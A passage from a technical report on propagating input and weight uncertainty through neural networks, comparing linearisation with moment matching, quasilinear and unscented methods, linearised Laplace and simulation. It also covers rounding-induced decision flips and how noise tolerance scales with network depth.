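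In a large network, some units will almost certainly cross their kinks. If 1,000 units are each two standard deviations from their kinks, about 23 of them cross in an average draw. To judge which crossings matter, one can multiply the error in each unit's variance by the squared derivative of the network's output with respect to that unit's output. This derivative must cover only the layers after the unit, because the ordinary backpropagated signal also includes the unit's own slope, which is zero when the unit is off. The estimate treats units separately, so the combined error from correlated units can be larger or smaller than their individual errors suggest.

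### What the optimality theorem covers

Petersen and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU with a Gaussian input, linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation to the output in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any one event. The best approximation is the input distribution itself if the input mean is zero or positive, and a point mass at zero, meaning a certain output of zero, if the mean is negative.

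To prove this, let p₀ be the probability that the input is negative. The ReLU's output is zero with probability p₀, and above zero it has the same density as the input. A Gaussian with nonzero variance assigns zero probability to any single value, so its distance from the true distribution is at least p₀. The input distribution achieves this minimum because it matches the true density everywhere above zero. A point mass at zero has a distance of 1 − p₀, which is smaller only if p₀ is more than one half, and therefore only if μ is negative. At μ = 0 the two distances are equal.

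Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place, but not how far away it is. For a standard normal input, linearisation gives a variance of 1 instead of 0.34, even though no other Gaussian is closer in total variation. For someone who needs the variance, the obvious choice is a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, although it is no closer by this measure.

Petersen and colleagues also compared the two approximations for a single ReLU by the Wasserstein distance, which does account for how far probability must move. Linearisation was closer to the true distribution except when the mean was very near the kink. Their theorem covers one unit with one input, so it does not show that linearisation is optimal for a whole layer or a deep network, or that it gives an accurate covariance matrix.

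### Very wide networks

As mentioned earlier, very wide networks can be nearly linear in their weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain this with a network that has one input, m hidden units and fixed output weights vᵢ of 1 or −1:

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢx)

The factor 1/√m keeps the output at about the same size as the network gets wider. Each weight wᵢ affects only its own unit, so the Hessian with respect to the weights is diagonal, with entries

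vᵢ φ″(wᵢx) x² / √m

The curvature in any direction is at most the largest of these entries, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is x² times the average of φ′(wᵢx)², which does not shrink as m grows. This difference arises because the gradient combines small contributions from all m units, while the curvature in any direction is never larger than a single unit's contribution. For a weight change of fixed length, the quadratic term therefore vanishes as the network gets wider, but the linear term need not.

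Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The proof assumes that the activation functions are smooth, the output layer is linear, and the weights lie within a fixed distance of a random starting point. A narrow layer anywhere in the network, or a non-linear function at the output, can stop the network from being nearly linear in its weights. A classifier's raw scores may thus be nearly linear in the weights while the probabilities computed from them are not, which is a good reason to apply the covariance law to the scores.

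The fixed distance is a severe restriction for the covariance law. During training, each weight in Liu and colleagues' simple network moves by only about 1/√m, so the total length of the change stays roughly constant as the network widens. Rounding or hardware noise may instead give every weight an independent error with the same standard deviation s, whatever the width. The total length of the error then grows as s√m. Substituting this error into κ gives

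κ = ½ s²x² × (average of φ″²) / (average of φ′²)

The width has cancelled out, so a wider network is no closer to linear for this type of error. Only a smaller s helps.

The same network shows why width does not make a network linear in its inputs. The second derivative with respect to the input is

(1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ² φ″(wᵢx)

which is a sum over all m units. A sum of m terms with random signs is typically about √m in size, so it offsets the factor 1/√m and the curvature does not vanish. An input error disturbs every unit at once, and adding more units does not dilute it.

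The theorem also does not cover most ordinary trained networks. Liu and colleagues note that if a network is wide enough, gradient descent with a squared-error loss ends within a fixed distance of the starting point, so the result can extend to trained weights. But many practical networks use ReLUs, and few are known to be wide enough. At a width of 1,000, the factor 1/√m is still 0.03, and the constants that multiply it in the proof can grow exponentially with depth. For a network in use, measuring the departure from linearity directly is more informative.

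### A checking procedure

The following check works for both smooth and ReLU networks. It needs only the Jacobian–vector products described earlier and a few hundred runs of the network.

1. Choose several operating points, including some with unusual inputs. At each one, compute the output's standard deviation from the covariance law.
2. For a ReLU network, compute every unit's distance from its kink. Note the units within about three standard deviations that have a strong effect on the output.
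3. Draw several hundred input and parameter errors from the assumed distributions, including any correlation between them. For each draw, run the full network and subtract both the unperturbed output and the change that the first-order model predicts. The remainder is the residual.
4. Divide the root-mean-square residual by the standard deviation from the law. Call the result ε.

The true standard deviation differs from the predicted one by at most a fraction ε of the predicted value, and the mean shifts by at most ε predicted standard deviations. The first bound holds because adding a residual to a random quantity can't change its standard deviation by more than the residual's standard deviation. Both bounds hold for any error distribution with finite variances, apart from sampling error in ε.

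In the running example, ε is about 0.04 when the input standard deviation is 0.1. It rises to about 0.27 when the input standard deviation is 0.5, although the actual output standard deviation is only 3 per cent above the predicted one. The bound is often this loose because it allows for a residual perfectly correlated with the linear part. The same draws also give a corrected variance, which is the law's variance plus the residual's variance plus twice the covariance between the residual and the linear part.

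Step 2 is necessary because a few hundred draws can miss a rare crossing. If a crossing has a probability of 0.1 per cent, 500 draws miss it about 61 per cent of the time. Random draws also don't test worst-case perturbations, which can change the output far more than random errors of the same size.

If ε is too large, repeating step 3 with all the errors halved helps to find the cause. The effects of curvature and of products of errors grow with the square of the error size, so if they are the cause, ε should fall by about half. If ε hardly changes, an influential unit is probably almost exactly at its kink, where the slope changes however small the errors are. If ε falls by much more than half, the cause is probably units that are further from their kinks and cross them only when the errors are larger.

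An engineer who needs the variance at only a few operating points can get it directly from a simulation. For many operating points, moment matching takes less computation. It computes the mean and covariance after each layer and treats the values entering the next layer as Gaussian. Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for one such step for several activation functions, including ReLU. Adams and Venturi suggest extending these methods to joint input and parameter errors as future work.

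Moment matching can fail in deeper networks, as Kuang and Lin show with an example that uses threshold units. A hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is 100 (an arbitrary size) if that value exceeds 3 and zero otherwise, so the true output is always zero. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This Gaussian exceeds 3 in 2.3 per cent of draws, which gives the output a standard deviation of about 15.

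## How the approximation compares with simulation

The Monte Carlo simulations used to test the covariance law have their own sampling error. With M draws and a roughly Gaussian output, the simulated standard deviation typically has a relative error of 1/√(2M), which is 7 per cent for 100 draws, 0.2 per cent for 100,000 and 0.07 per cent for a million.

Thompson and McCrory observed this sampling error in isolation, because their formulas for one hidden ReLU layer are exact. They compared the formulas with simulations for 40 test samples, using a battery network with two inputs and 12 hidden units. When they increased the number of draws from a thousand to a million, the gap between the simulated and exact variances shrank by a factor of 31, close to the factor of 32 expected from sampling error alone.

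### One function learned at three depths

Diamzon and Venturi trained leaky ReLU networks with 1, 5 and 20 hidden layers of 64 units to turn one function into another. A network receives the input function f as 31 values at fixed points between −1 and 1, and returns 31 values of the output function

g(s) = ∫ [s f(x) + sin(πs²) cos(x) f(x) f′(x)] dx

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. They added independent uniform noise between −β and β to every input value, left the weights exact, and compared the linearised predictions with 100,000 runs of the network.

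For β = 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.87, the paper lists the correlations between ten pairs of outputs. Linearisation agrees with the simulation to two decimal places for six pairs and is off by 0.02 to 0.05 for the other four. For outputs 6 and 16, it gives −0.77 and the simulation gives −0.73. All four of these pairs involve output 16, which is the value of g at s = 0. Both terms of the formula are zero there, so the correct output is zero for every input, and anything the network returns is training error.

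Correlations are a lenient test, however, because they would be the same even if every predicted standard deviation were double the correct value. The paper describes the means and variances as highly accurate too, but gives no figures for them. The shapes of the distributions agree less well. From β = 1 upwards, the simulated distributions start to lose their symmetry, and some have heavier tails than the linearised ones.

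Diamzon and Venturi also trained networks on a simpler operator that is linear in f, and the agreement was excellent even at β = 2. This is a weak test, because a network that has learned a linear function well is nearly linear.

### Whether errors cancel with depth

Diamzon and Venturi suggest that the agreement is good because errors tend to cancel as they pass through a deep network, so that linearisation works best in deep networks. Their evidence is a plot in which the error concentrates around zero as the number of layers grows.

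The plotted quantity, as the paper defines it, is only part of the error. Let eᵢ be the difference between the true and linearised outputs of layer i, and let Δᵢ be the new error from units of that layer that cross their kinks. Then

eᵢ = DᵢWᵢeᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ

The error in the network's output is W_{H+1}e_H, which includes error passed on from earlier layers. The paper's formula, the absolute value of W_{H+1}Δ_H, covers only the last hidden layer's contribution. In a network with 20 layers, more of the error can arise in earlier layers, so the last layer's contribution could shrink even if the total error did not.

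Another reason to expect depth to make little difference in this experiment is that all the networks learned the same operator. If two networks return the same outputs for all the noisy inputs and have the same input Jacobian at the operating point, their linearisation errors are identical, however many layers each has. The paper's plots fit this explanation better than they fit cancellation, since the output distributions deviate from the linearised ones in much the same way with 1 layer as with 20.

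Petersen and colleagues found that the error grew with depth in leaky ReLU classifiers. At an input standard deviation of 1, the overlap between the linearised and simulated output distributions, where 1 means identical, was 0.96, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.86 for networks with 1, 2, 4 and 6 hidden layers. These networks had a steeper negative slope (0.1 instead of 0.01) and a different task, and networks of different depth may have learned different functions. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of depth either, but it does show that cancellation is not a general rule.

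### Iris classifiers at several noise levels

Petersen and colleagues ran most of their tests on iris classifiers like the one described earlier, with 1 to 24 hidden layers. They drew a million noisy inputs for each test and averaged over ten trained networks and ten flowers. The main method they compared against was DVIA, an approximate form of moment matching that carries the full covariance matrix from layer to layer. The table gives each method's overlap with the simulated distribution.

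| Input standard deviation | 1 hidden layer: linearised | 1 hidden layer: DVIA | 4 hidden layers: linearised | 4 hidden layers: DVIA | 24 hidden layers: linearised | 24 hidden layers: DVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

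By this measure, DVIA is as good as or better than linearisation with one hidden layer, and linearisation is better in the deeper networks. The two largest noise levels are stress tests. Iris measurements range from 0.1 to about 8 cm, so unless the data were rescaled, a noise standard deviation of 10 is larger than any of the measurements.

The output standard deviations tell a different story. For the network with four hidden layers, an appendix gives the ratio of predicted to true standard deviation for each of the three outputs:

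| Input standard deviation | Linearised | DVIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 to 1.02 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.98 to 2.25 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.61 to 2.89 | 0.34 to 0.38 |

Linearisation is accurate up to a noise standard deviation of 1 and then overestimates the spread by a factor of two to three, while DVIA underestimates it by a similar factor. These ratios level off because the biases and the original flower hardly matter when the noise is very large. The output of a ReLU network without biases scales in proportion to its input, so the true and predicted spreads both grow in proportion to the noise.

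The two tables seem to conflict because overlap is a poor guide to whether the variance is right. Like total variation for a single ReLU, it favours approximations that match the bulk of an irregular distribution. At a standard deviation of 10, linearisation predicts about twice the true spread but still achieves an overlap of 0.76. Petersen and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of 1,000 random draws. Its mean and covariance should be close to the true ones, yet its overlap is only 0.71.

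The paper's main table gives an overlap of 0.81 for simulation with 100 draws at the lowest noise level, but the appendix lists that figure under five draws. With 100 draws the overlap is 0.95, much closer to the 0.98 for linearisation.

On ResNet-18, the predicted probabilities of each class were compared with simulated ones for 500 images, using 5,000 draws for the simulation. The average total variation distance between them was 0.0007 for pixel noise of 0.01 and 0.037 for noise of 0.1. When only variances were kept and covariances were dropped, the distances were 0.003 and 0.049. At the higher noise level, the distance had a standard deviation of 0.11 across images, three times its mean, so the prediction was much worse than average for some images.

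### Replacing the slope with an average

Linearisation fails near a kink because it uses the slope at a single point. Several other methods instead average over the distribution of the unit's incoming value.

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* gives the covariance of two units' outputs as a series. Let the incoming values be Gaussian with means μᵢ and μⱼ, standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, and correlation ρ. For ReLUs, the series begins with

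ρσᵢσⱼ Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ) Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ)

The first term of the series is the linearised covariance with each slope of 0 or 1 replaced by the probability that the unit is on. Later terms contain ρ², ρ³ and so on. If the inputs to the two units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.5, the exact covariance of the outputs is 0.145. The first term alone gives 0.125, while linearisation gives 0.5 or 0, depending on the slope chosen at the kink. Over a wide range of means, the paper reports a maximum error of 0.02 for the first term and 0.0004 for four terms, compared with 0.12 for the approximation used in DVIA.

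Stopping at the first term amounts to quasilinear approximation, a technique from control engineering. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating uncertainty from feed-forward network based sensing using quasi-linear approximation*, apply it to neural networks by replacing each activation function with its expected gain. For a ReLU with a Gaussian input, that gain is Φ(μ/σ). Used on its own, it gives these output variances, as fractions of σ²:

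| Mean incoming value | Linearised | Quasilinear | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2σ | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| −σ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| σ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2σ | 1 | 0.955 | 0.960 |

The quasilinear variance is always too low, because every term it drops from the variance series is a square. In every row, it is still closer to the simulated variance than linearisation is. Zhang and colleagues also report that it is more accurate than traditional linearisation.

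In *A Stochastic Polynomial Expansion for Uncertainty Propagation Through Networks*, Zhang and Ching (2025) restore some of the higher-order terms that linearisation drops. To limit computation, they apply the different powers in the polynomial to independent Gaussian variables. They derive formulas for seven activation functions and report significantly more accurate layer-wise distributions than linearisation. The improvement matters most for moderate to large input errors.

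Other recent work still assumes that errors are small. *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* (2025) adapts error propagation from physics and engineering to regression and image classification in the semiconductor industry. The method needs only the weights and biases of a trained network, and the paper describes its results as provably correct. But Adams and Venturi class it with methods that linearise in the input, so the guarantee can hold only where the linear approximation is accurate.

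### Moment matching and the unscented transform

Keeping the whole series, or using exact formulas for it, gives full moment matching. The *Analytic Solution* paper tested this with 75,000 draws and 200 repetitions per network. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the simulated variance of each of the ten class scores was on average 0.1 to 0.9 per cent above the calculated one. For random networks with four or eight layers, the differences were 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. A variance from 75,000 draws is uncertain by about 0.5 per cent, and averaging 200 of them reduces this to 0.04 per cent. Moment matching therefore does tend to underestimate the variance here, though by too little to matter for most purposes. The paper did not test the covariance law on the same networks, so its results do not show how much accuracy linearisation would have lost.

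Kuang and Lin compared the approximation with simulation in 108 test cases, using 36 networks at three levels of input variance. They also tested the unscented transform, which runs the full network at a few carefully chosen inputs and computes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. For one uncertain input, the points might be the mean and one point on either side. The method needs no derivatives, but it can be badly wrong if the points miss the variation in the output. In Kuang and Lin's example, a sine wave crosses zero at all three points, so the calculated variance is zero.

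Errors were measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a Gaussian with the simulated mean and covariance. At large input variance, the median KL divergence of linearisation was 340 times that of exact moment matching, compared with 33 times for the 1995 version of the unscented transform and 2,000 times for the 2002 version. At small variance, moment matching was also more accurate than linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

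These ratios exaggerate the differences in error because, for small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the mean or standard deviation. A ratio of 340 therefore corresponds to an error about 18 times as large. A ratio also cannot show whether linearisation was good enough. If one method is wrong by 1 per cent and another by 0.1 per cent, the divergence ratio is 100, but most engineers would accept either method.

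The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Approximate cost at one operating point |
|---|---|
| Covariance law, input term | d_x forward or d_y backward sweeps |
| Covariance law, parameter term | d_y backward sweeps, plus multiplication by Σ_θ |
| Moment matching with full covariances | order n³ operations for a layer of n units |
| Quasilinear or polynomial expansion with full covariances | order n² operations for the activations, plus the weight multiplication |
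| Unscented transform | 2N + 1 runs for N uncertain quantities |
| Monte Carlo | M runs |

An ordinary run takes about n² operations per layer of width n, so moment matching takes as much computation as a number of runs proportional to n. Petersen and colleagues estimated that one pass with DVIA through their digit classifier would take more computation than 12,500 ordinary passes. Zhang and Ching report that their expansion takes order n² operations, comparable to linearisation. In a dense layer, however, multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights on both sides takes order n³ operations, whichever rule is used for the activations.

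The unscented transform is practical for a handful of inputs but needs too many runs for weights. The 183-parameter network from the start of this report, with its three inputs, would need 373 runs, and a network with 25 million parameters would need 50 million. Monte Carlo avoids this growth because the sampling error in one output's variance depends on the number of draws and the shape of the output distribution, not directly on the number of parameters.

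The covariance law is the obvious choice for small errors and few outputs. Moment matching is usually more accurate for larger input errors in a network of moderate width. However, Kuang and Lin's version does not cover the softmax function, so it excludes the attention layers of language models. Simulation may be the only practical option for a large network with large errors.

### Linearised Laplace

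All the comparisons so far hold the weights fixed. The best-developed use of the parameter term is in Bayesian statistics, where the uncertainty in the weights comes from limited training data. The Laplace approximation describes that uncertainty by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. For a network with one output and measurement noise of variance v, a common version uses the covariance matrix A⁻¹, where

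A = τI + (1/v) Σₙ J_θ(xₙ)ᵀ J_θ(xₙ)

The sum runs over the training inputs xₙ, and 1/τ is the variance of each weight before training.

One way to turn this Gaussian into a prediction is to draw sets of weights from it and run the full network with each. The other, linearised Laplace, uses the first-order expansion in the parameters, which gives an output variance of J_θ A⁻¹ J_θᵀ. This is the parameter term of the covariance law with Σ_θ = A⁻¹, and it has the same form as the error bar of Williams and colleagues. Adams and Venturi cite Immer and colleagues (2021) for this approach as a way to avoid sampling, under the name "GLM predictive" (GLM stands for generalised linear model).

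Running the full network can be less accurate than using an approximation to it, as a network with two weights, y = w₁w₂x, shows. Suppose that 100 measurements at x = 1 average 1, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that τ = 1, and that training ends very close to w₁ = w₂ = 1. The data fix the product w₁w₂ to within 0.01, but not how it is divided between the two weights. Raising both weights changes the output, so A⁻¹ has a tiny variance in that direction. Raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the variance in that direction stays at 1, its value before training.

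At x = 1, both derivatives are 1, and linearised Laplace gives a standard deviation of 0.01, which is correct. Sampling gives a very different answer. If a draw raises w₁ by b and lowers w₂ by b, the full network returns

(1 + b)(1 − b) = 1 − b²

The variance of b is 0.5, so the average output is about 0.5 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The weights that fit the data lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but the Gaussian spreads out along a tangent to that curve, so the sampled networks fit their training data poorly.

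The matrix A leaves out the second derivatives of the network, so it is exact for fitting the linearised network to the data, rather than the original network. Predictions from the linearised network are therefore consistent with A, whereas sampling draws weights from the linearised network's distribution and runs them through the original network. This mismatch can be severe in large networks, because the data barely constrain the weights in many directions.

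This argument does not apply to physical weight errors. If w₁ and w₂ were analogue components whose values actually varied this much, the output would have a standard deviation of 0.7, and linearisation would not predict it. Simulation with the full network is the right reference for hardware errors, but for a Laplace approximation it may be less accurate than the linear model it is used to test.

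Linearisation can also fail in the Bayesian setting, as the low-rank adaptation example showed.

### Recent tests with uncertain weights

Some newer Bayesian methods propagate uncertainty through the network layer by layer instead of using one Jacobian. Kuang and Lin list *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025) among the methods that linearise the activations and keep only variances.

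Researchers often judge such methods by how well the trained network predicts new data, which is a poor test of the propagation itself. Kuang and Lin give the example of a program that wrongly takes the variance of aZ to be 2a instead of a², where Z is a standard normal variable. Training can still reach any target variance by choosing a different a, so the predictions look fine. In the *Analytic Solution* experiments, more accurate covariances improved predictions only modestly on average over nine datasets, and made them slightly worse on one.

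Kuang and Lin therefore trained Bayesian networks with one hidden layer by sampling, froze the resulting weight distribution, and then compared the propagation methods with simulation. They used 11 regression datasets, with the inputs known exactly. On the two datasets they highlight, their formulas came closest to the simulated mean and variance, ahead of the series method with up to five terms. Even with one hidden layer, the result is not exact, because the output layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain hidden values. The test did not include the covariance law itself.

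### Inputs and weights together

Formulas for joint errors are easier to find than tests of them. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) gives the variance of one unit in a linear layer with independent errors in its weights wⱼ, inputs xⱼ and bias b:

Var(z) = Σⱼ [(w̄ⱼ² + Var(wⱼ)) Var(xⱼ) + x̄ⱼ² Var(wⱼ)] + Var(b)

where bars denote means. The formula includes the product Var(wⱼ)Var(xⱼ), which the covariance law drops, but it ignores correlations between the layer's inputs. In a deep network this is often a bad trade, because the product is usually small, while ignoring correlations made the predicted spread of the iris networks far too small. The *Analytic Solution* paper quotes a version that keeps both, but its simulation tests vary only the inputs.

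The other papers also don't report a joint test of input and weight errors in a network that runs once. Diamzon and Venturi, Petersen and colleagues, and Thompson and McCrory vary inputs alone, and Kuang and Lin vary either inputs or weights. In their review of earlier work, Adams and Venturi name several papers that linearise in the input and one that linearises in the parameters, but none that does both. Their forecasting experiments are the only simulations described here that sample both kinds of error, but they apply the network hundreds of times in a row.

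A network can look nearly linear when input errors and weight errors are simulated separately, but be noticeably less linear in use, when both occur together. Suppose a ReLU is two standard deviations from its kink under input errors alone, and also under weight errors alone. It crosses the kink in 2.3 per cent of draws in each test. When independent errors of both kinds occur together, the standard deviation of its incoming value rises by a factor of √2, so the distance to the kink falls to 1.4 standard deviations and the unit crosses in 7.9 per cent of draws.

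## What the output covariance says about stability

The covariance law gives a matrix, Σ_y, but assessing stability usually requires a single number. There are several ways to reduce Σ_y to one number, and they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### Three ways to summarise the matrix

The trace of Σ_y is the sum of the output variances. For errors with mean zero, it equals the average squared length of the output error vector. It works well as an overall measure of output error when the outputs share a unit and matter equally, such as the three coordinates of an object's position.

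The largest eigenvalue of Σ_y is the largest variance that any linear combination of the outputs can have when its squared coefficients sum to 1. It is useful when nobody knows which combination a later calculation will use.

A classifier's decision depends on the gap between two scores. If the scores are y_a and y_b, the variance of their gap is

s² = Σ_aa + Σ_bb − 2Σ_ab

where the entries come from Σ_y. The covariance matters here because an error that raises both scores equally leaves the decision unchanged. Consider two classifiers, each with two scores of equal variance:

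| | Variance of each score | Correlation | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0.99 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| Classifier B | 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.398 |

Classifier B's scores are ten times more stable than classifier A's, but the gap between B's scores has twenty times the variance of A's gap. If the margins are equal, A's decisions are more stable.

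The gap variance also takes little computation. Because the gap is a single output, one backward sweep starting with 1 at y_a and −1 at y_b gives all the derivatives required.

### The chance that a decision flips

Suppose that class a leads class b by a margin m = y_a − y_b at the operating point. The decision flips if errors reduce the gap by more than m. Under the first-order model with Gaussian errors of mean zero, the probability of this is

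Φ(−m/s)

The same formula works for a threshold, with m as the distance from the output to the threshold and s as the output's standard deviation. In the running example, the output is 4 and its variance is 0.15. If an alarm goes off when the output falls below 3, then m = 1, s = 0.39 and the probability of an alarm is Φ(−2.58), or 0.5 per cent. If we include the products of errors that the law omits, the probability changes only slightly, to about 0.45 per cent.

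Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound for errors that may not be Gaussian. It states that a quantity with standard deviation s is at least m away from its mean with a probability of at most s²/m². If the error distribution is symmetric, half of that probability at most lies on the side that flips the decision, so the bound is

s²/(2m²)

In the example, this bound is 7.5 per cent, fifteen times the Gaussian figure. Without symmetry, the one-sided version of the inequality gives s²/(s² + m²), or 13 per cent. Both bounds hold without assuming a particular shape of distribution, but only if s is correct, so they still depend on the linearity checks described earlier.

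With more than two classes, any other class can overtake the top one, and the sum of their probabilities of doing so is an upper bound on the probability that the predicted class changes. A lower-ranked class can be more likely to overtake than the runner-up if its gap to the top class varies more. For example, a class that trails by 2 overtakes in about 0.003 per cent of draws if the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that trails by 3 overtakes in 2.3 per cent if the standard deviation is 1.5.

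A flip means that the perturbed network predicts a different class from the unperturbed network, which may itself be wrong. The flip probability is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy lost to the errors, but it does not measure accuracy.

### How often a rounded classifier disagrees

Both terms of the law apply to low-precision arithmetic, because it rounds inputs as well as weights. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (Sakr, Patil and colleagues, 2016) bounds how often rounding changes the class chosen by a support vector machine, which classifies x by the sign of wᵀx + b.

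Let Δ_x be the rounding step for the inputs and Δ_w the step for the weights and the bias. The derivatives are w with respect to the inputs, x with respect to the weights, and 1 with respect to the bias. Each rounding error has variance Δ²/12, so the covariance law gives

s² = [Δ_x²‖w‖² + Δ_w²(‖x‖² + 1)] / 12

The margin is m = |wᵀx + b|. Inserting both into s²/(2m²) and averaging over inputs gives the published bound on the probability of a mismatch:

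p ≤ (1/24) × { Δ_x²‖w‖² E[1/m²] + Δ_w² E[(‖x‖² + 1)/m²] }

One more bit for the inputs halves Δ_x and divides the first term by four but leaves the second term unchanged, so extra input precision barely reduces the variance once weight rounding dominates. Like the law, the formula leaves out the product of the two rounding errors, which adds less than 0.3 per cent to the variance with 30 inputs and six bits for each input and weight.

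The average of 1/m² is less reliable because a single input very close to the boundary can contribute more than 1, although no probability exceeds 1. For a continuous distribution of inputs that includes the boundary, the average is usually infinite. Capping each input's contribution at one half, the largest probability that a symmetric continuous error can produce, fixes both problems.

Sakr and colleagues fixed the weights at six bits in simulations on a breast-cancer dataset and found that five-bit inputs were enough to reach their target accuracy. Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag extended the approach to deep networks in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Backpropagation computes the derivatives, so an engineer can choose a precision without simulating every candidate.

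Rounding errors affect the decision more in some layers than in others. Sakr and Shanbhag (2018), in *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm*, compute a gain for each layer's weights and activations from one forward and one backward pass over a sample of data. The gain times Δ²/12 is the contribution to the mismatch probability. They then choose the number of bits so that all contributions are about equal. A layer with 16 times the gain of another needs a quarter of the step size, or two more bits.

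With a target mismatch of 1 per cent, the method reduced the accuracy of four image classifiers by at most 0.56 per cent. Removing one bit everywhere made the results noticeably worse, so the bit assignment was close to the minimum. However, the experiments also rounded the gradients during training, so they do not separately measure how tight the bound is for a trained network.

### How tolerance changes with depth

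Rounding errors enter a deeper network in more places, and more layers can amplify them. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how much error networks of different depths tolerate. Tarawneh added Gaussian noise to every weight matrix and every set of activations entering a multiplication, with a standard deviation of η times the root-mean-square value of that matrix or set. The noise floor η_c is the value of η at which accuracy falls halfway to chance.

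The theory builds on the trace of the output covariance. Let aᵢ be the root-mean-square value at noise source i, and let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of the scores with respect to that source. Because the sources are independent, the trace is η² Σᵢ aᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖², where ‖Jᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ. Dividing the trace by η² and by the mean squared length of the score vector gives G², the square of the amplification.

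As described above, the trace is flawed because it counts errors that raise all scores equally. Tarawneh therefore weights the score errors with the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities. This weighting removes those errors and gives almost no weight to classes with tiny probabilities. It makes little difference for classifiers with ten classes, but for nine language models the unweighted G was useless as a predictor because the product η_cG varied over two orders of magnitude.

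If accuracy depends on the noise only through ηG, then

η_c = Λ/G

for some constant Λ. If every layer also contributes about equally to G², then G² grows linearly with the number of layers D, and G grows like √D. Residual networks can avoid this growth. Each of their blocks adds c times its result to its own input, and the growth rate of G² is proportional to c², so setting c = 1/√D cancels it.

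The theory predicts that G and 1/η_c grow as the same power of depth. The table shows the measured exponents with 95 per cent intervals. A positive exponent means that deeper networks tolerate less noise.

| Network | Exponent of G | Exponent of 1/η_c | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, plain | 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60) | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 1.39–1.81 |
| Fully connected, residual, c = 1/√8 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.36) | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.49) | 1.67–1.77 |
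| Fully connected, residual, c = 1/√D | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 1.69–1.78 |
| Convolutional, plain | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | 1.40–1.43 |
| Convolutional, residual, c = 1 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 1.40–1.61 |
| Vision transformer, c = 1/√D | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.15 to −0.11) | 1.28–1.37 |
| GPT-2, 12 to 48 layers | −0.57 (−0.85 to −0.28) | −0.53 (−0.59 to −0.47) | 1.01–1.13 |

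The intervals overlap for 12 of the 13 architectures that Tarawneh trained. The exception is the plain fully connected network with 32 units per layer, and its two exponents are closer at 128 units (0.47 and 0.53). Overlap is a lenient test when most exponents are near zero. Λ gives better evidence because it varies little, averaging 1.45 across all the trained architectures and depths with a standard deviation of 14 per cent. Measuring G with tiny noise therefore predicts fairly well how much noise destroys the accuracy. The GPT-2 trend may not be due to depth, because the deeper models are also wider.

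The number of bits needed depends on the rounding rule. If the step is proportional to the largest value, each extra bit halves the relative error. Another common rule, which sets the step from the average magnitude, needs two extra bits to halve it. Under that rule, the plain fully connected network needed 1.24 more bits for every doubling of depth, compared with a predicted 1.31. The vision transformer with c = 1/√D needed fewer bits as it got deeper, from 3.0 at 2 layers to 2.3 at 32.

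Tarawneh changed the median margin, relative to the size of the scores, by a factor of up to five, and the noise floor moved by at most 16 per cent, much less than Φ(−m/s) would suggest. This is a good reason not to predict the point of collapse from a typical margin. It doesn't test whether the formula gives the probability that small errors flip a single decision, because the noise floor describes a whole test set under noise large enough to ruin accuracy.

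Two of the language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, also failed a linearity check. Their measured G changed by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 respectively when the noise rose from 0.2 to 1 per cent, so no first-order theory applies to them. Pythia-410M passed the check but had a Λ of 3.7, which Tarawneh could not explain.

A smaller output covariance is evidence of stability under small errors, but that stability may not carry over to large ones. Training with noise reduced G² to between 30 and 40 per cent of its former value at every depth tested, so both shallow and deep networks became less sensitive to small errors. Shallow networks also tolerated roughly twice as much noise as before, but this benefit shrank with depth, and plain fully connected networks of 24 layers still collapsed at about the same noise level as before.

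### Average and worst-case perturbations

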